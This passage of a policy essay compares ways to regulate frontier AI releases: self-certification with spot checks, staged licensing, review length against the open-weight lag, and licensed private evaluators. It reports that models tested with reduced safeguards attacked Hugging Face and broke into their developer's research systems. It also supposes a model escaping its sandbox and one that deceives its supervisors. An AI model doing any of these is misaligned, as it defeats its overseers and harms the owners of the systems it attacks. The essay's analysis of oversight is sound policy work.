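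A government laboratory then opens ordinary accounts and tries variations of the tests on some of the models. The penalty for a false declaration has to reflect how often the laboratory catches one. Suppose the developer suspects that Heron would fail, but expects to earn an extra $300 million by releasing it now instead of fixing it. If the laboratory checks half of all models and finds 60 percent of the serious faults in those, the chance of getting caught is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The penalty must therefore exceed

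$300 million / 0.3 = $1 billion.

California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

This design is attractive because it is fast. Heron reaches the public in month 7, as the developer planned, and officials have no application to delay. Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that AI models are more like software, publishing or speech than like drugs, and that Americans have long rejected government pre-approval of speech. Castro also thinks the deeper cybersecurity problem is insecure software, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI. That is a good reason to fix the software, but the repairs would take years, and Heron could start finding vulnerabilities on the day of its release.

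Weak standards are a more serious problem for self-certification than dishonest developers, because a developer can truthfully declare that a model passes the published tests even if it has a dangerous ability that those tests leave out.

The spot checks can also come too late. In October the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This was responsible, but Maier notes that outsiders could not check the company's figures until they had the weights, and by then a recall would have been useless.

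### Licenses for training, staff use and release

Under staged licensing, the developer only has to show before training that Heron can't get out of its sandbox, which is easier than showing that it will be safe to sell. Inspectors could test this by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.

The training license would also have to cover safety tests, since testing can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so the company could measure their full hacking ability. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. Approval and self-certification would both require tests of this kind, so a law that demanded thorough testing without checking the containment could cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent.

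The second license lets staff use Heron, perhaps only on certain projects and with every session logged. The agency can then examine real use before it decides on release. Suppose staff run 2 million sessions in two months without a serious incident. By the rule of three, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious incidents is below 1.5 per million sessions. If the public ran 100 million sessions a day, there could still be up to 150 incidents a day. The estimate also assumes that someone would notice an incident and that the public would use Heron as the staff did, but few employees will try to commit crimes with it.

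OpenAI already takes its models through similar stages. Its November account describes research in sandboxes, internal use with alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release with protection against misuse. OpenAI reviews a model before moving it to the next stage, and a board committee oversees the company's leaders when they decide on safeguards. OpenAI also thinks developers should need safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and a licensing agency could accept that documentation as an application. The steps would change little compared with who makes the decision, which would pass to someone who doesn't work for a company that profits from Heron's release.

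If Heron escaped its sandbox in the third month of training, the licensing agency could suspend the training license. The board in *Certified Safe* could also stop the run, but a government that relied on pre-release declarations would not yet have the power to act. If someone got around Heron's safeguards after release, the government could act under any of the designs. A licensing agency would have the extra option of ending public access while letting the developer's staff work on a repair.

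One argument against staged licensing is the one Justice Douglas made about Fermi 1. By month 10 the developer has spent perhaps $1 billion and its staff depend on Heron, so an official will find it hard to refuse the third and last license. A refusal would also leave the developer free to keep using Heron for its own research, while the public would get none of the benefits and learn little about what the company has. The agency would need to limit what the developer's staff may do with Heron and reopen the second license when it refuses the third.

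### A twelve-month review and a three-month lead

A rival may publish the weights of an equally capable model while Heron is under review. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index that combines many tests. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier.

If Heron were ready for release today and an equal open-weight model followed in 93 days, a twelve-month review would clear Heron

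365 − 93 = 272 days

after anyone could download its equal.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't see or train for. The next table shows how long Heron would be on sale before an open-weight model matched it.

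| Length of review | If the lag is 93 days | If it is 4 months | If it is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63 days | 92 days | 244 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | 32 days | 184 days |
| 180 days | Heron arrives 87 days later | Heron arrives 58 days later | 94 days |
| 365 days | Heron arrives 272 days later | Heron arrives 243 days later | Heron arrives 91 days later |

A twelve-month review is longer than every one of these estimates of the lag. Castro's point that American restrictions would not stop foreign open-weight models is therefore a strong argument against long reviews, but a much weaker one against a 30-day review.

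This calculation has several weaknesses. Raschka counts from the day a closed model went on sale, but developers may have had equally good models privately before then. A long review might also slow rivals, if they learn from the outputs of models already on sale. Two models with the same overall score need not be equally dangerous, as Moonshot's work on exploits suggests. The 93-day figure also depends on when the lag is measured. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4 and has grown by a day each day since.

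How much a delay improves safety depends on the kind of hazard. If the danger is that Heron can write exploits, an equally capable open-weight model will pose the same danger after three months, probably with weaker safeguards. That model will also bring most of the same benefits, so patients and programmers will lose less than they would from a full twelve months without either model. From then on, the review mainly harms the developer, which loses customers. But if the danger is a fault peculiar to Heron, such as a tendency to deceive its supervisors, the rival may not share it, and the agency has a good reason to hold Heron back until it finds out whether Heron has the fault.

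Starting the review early would help, but not enough by itself. If the agency did five of its twelve months of work while Heron was still training, the remaining seven months would still exceed a lag of three or four months.

Tiers would help more. Suppose the agency clears four models in five within 30 days, because they are no more dangerous than models it has already approved, and takes 180 days over the fifth. The average review is

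0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 180 = 60 days.

The agency needs a trigger for the long review. OpenAI has its own, and its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced the first model to meet it. The company concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A law would need a trigger that the developer couldn't adjust. The average also obscures the problem that the 180 days would apply to models like Heron, which are the kind rivals are racing to match.

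Security teams could use Heron during the review to find and fix flaws before an equally capable model became available to everyone. This would preserve some of the benefits of early release and make a short delay useful in itself. The lag roughly limits how much time they would have.

### Newcomers and political enemies

Suppose an application for approval costs $20 million to prepare. That adds 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but a company that could train a similar model for $1 million would spend twenty times as much on the application as on training. Established companies would also benefit from knowing the agency's staff and methods. *Certified Safe* calls the burden on newcomers a "shallow" problem, since few small firms train models above the threshold and the government could subsidize those that do.

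This is convincing only while frontier models stay expensive. The same proposal cites a projection that the cost of matching a model at its threshold will fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2028, a factor of about 3.5 a year. The agency would then have to review hundreds of small developers or raise the threshold and let dangerous models go unreviewed. Staged licensing has the same problem and would involve more applications. Self-certification is easier for newcomers, provided the tests are cheap to run.

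Political abuse is harder to price. Castro shares Conner's worry that an administration could use its power over releases against a company it dislikes.

But the government already has something like a veto. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, dislikes FDA-style approval but argues that the controls improvised in June were worse. Officials acted on verbal evidence, without a report from experts, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back. A statute could at least require officials to publish their reasons and allow an appeal. Londoño wants Congress to pass one that covers only significant risks.

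The most useful protection may be a deadline. If Heron can go on sale when the deadline passes unless the agency has refused it, an official who wants to punish the developer must refuse openly and defend the decision in court. If Heron stays blocked after the deadline, the official can do nothing while the company loses money. The first rule resembles the 1938 drug law and gives up part of the advantage of approval, because an agency that is merely unsure has to let the model through. Congress could let an unsure agency extend the deadline once if it gives written reasons. Staged licensing would need a deadline of this kind at each of its three stages, because officials could stall at any of them. Self-certification can also be abused, because a recall order can shut down a disliked company's model overnight unless a court can review it quickly.

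### Private evaluators with a government license

Some designs mix the regimes. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks, and license private firms to check that developers meet them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms, which would compete for the work. For Heron, a licensed evaluator would replace the board in *Certified Safe*, and the government would oversee the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this idea for the largest companies.

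Competition could produce faster reviews and better tests, and private firms can pay more than an agency for scarce experts. But competition could also make reviews more lenient. Suppose an evaluator will lose a $10 million contract if it fails Heron, and its license is worth $60 million. If the government retests one approved model in ten and revokes the license when it finds a bad one, passing a dangerous Heron costs the evaluator 0.1 × $60 million = $6 million on average, which is less than it would lose by failing the model. Retesting one in four raises the expected loss to $15 million, more than the contract is worth. These figures assume, optimistically, that a retest always finds the fault.

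An evaluator with only about five large customers can't easily afford to lose one, so it has a reason to please the developers it evaluates. The government could avoid this by assigning the evaluators itself and giving more work to those whose results best matched its own retests, so that they would compete on accuracy.

A pilot of sorts has begun. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. A licensed market would also need rules on these matters, but the government would write them.

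Another mixture would depend on whether a release can be reversed. The developer could self-certify Heron for use on its own servers, where it can switch the model off, but would need approval before publishing the weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own service on October 24 and released the weights eleven days later. A law could extend that interval to 90 days and let outside testers work on the hosted model during that time. Customers would lose little, since they could already use it. The rule would not address an escape during training, so Congress would have to add a training license. The rule would also bind only developers that American law can reach, which could leave out Beijing-based companies such as Moonshot.
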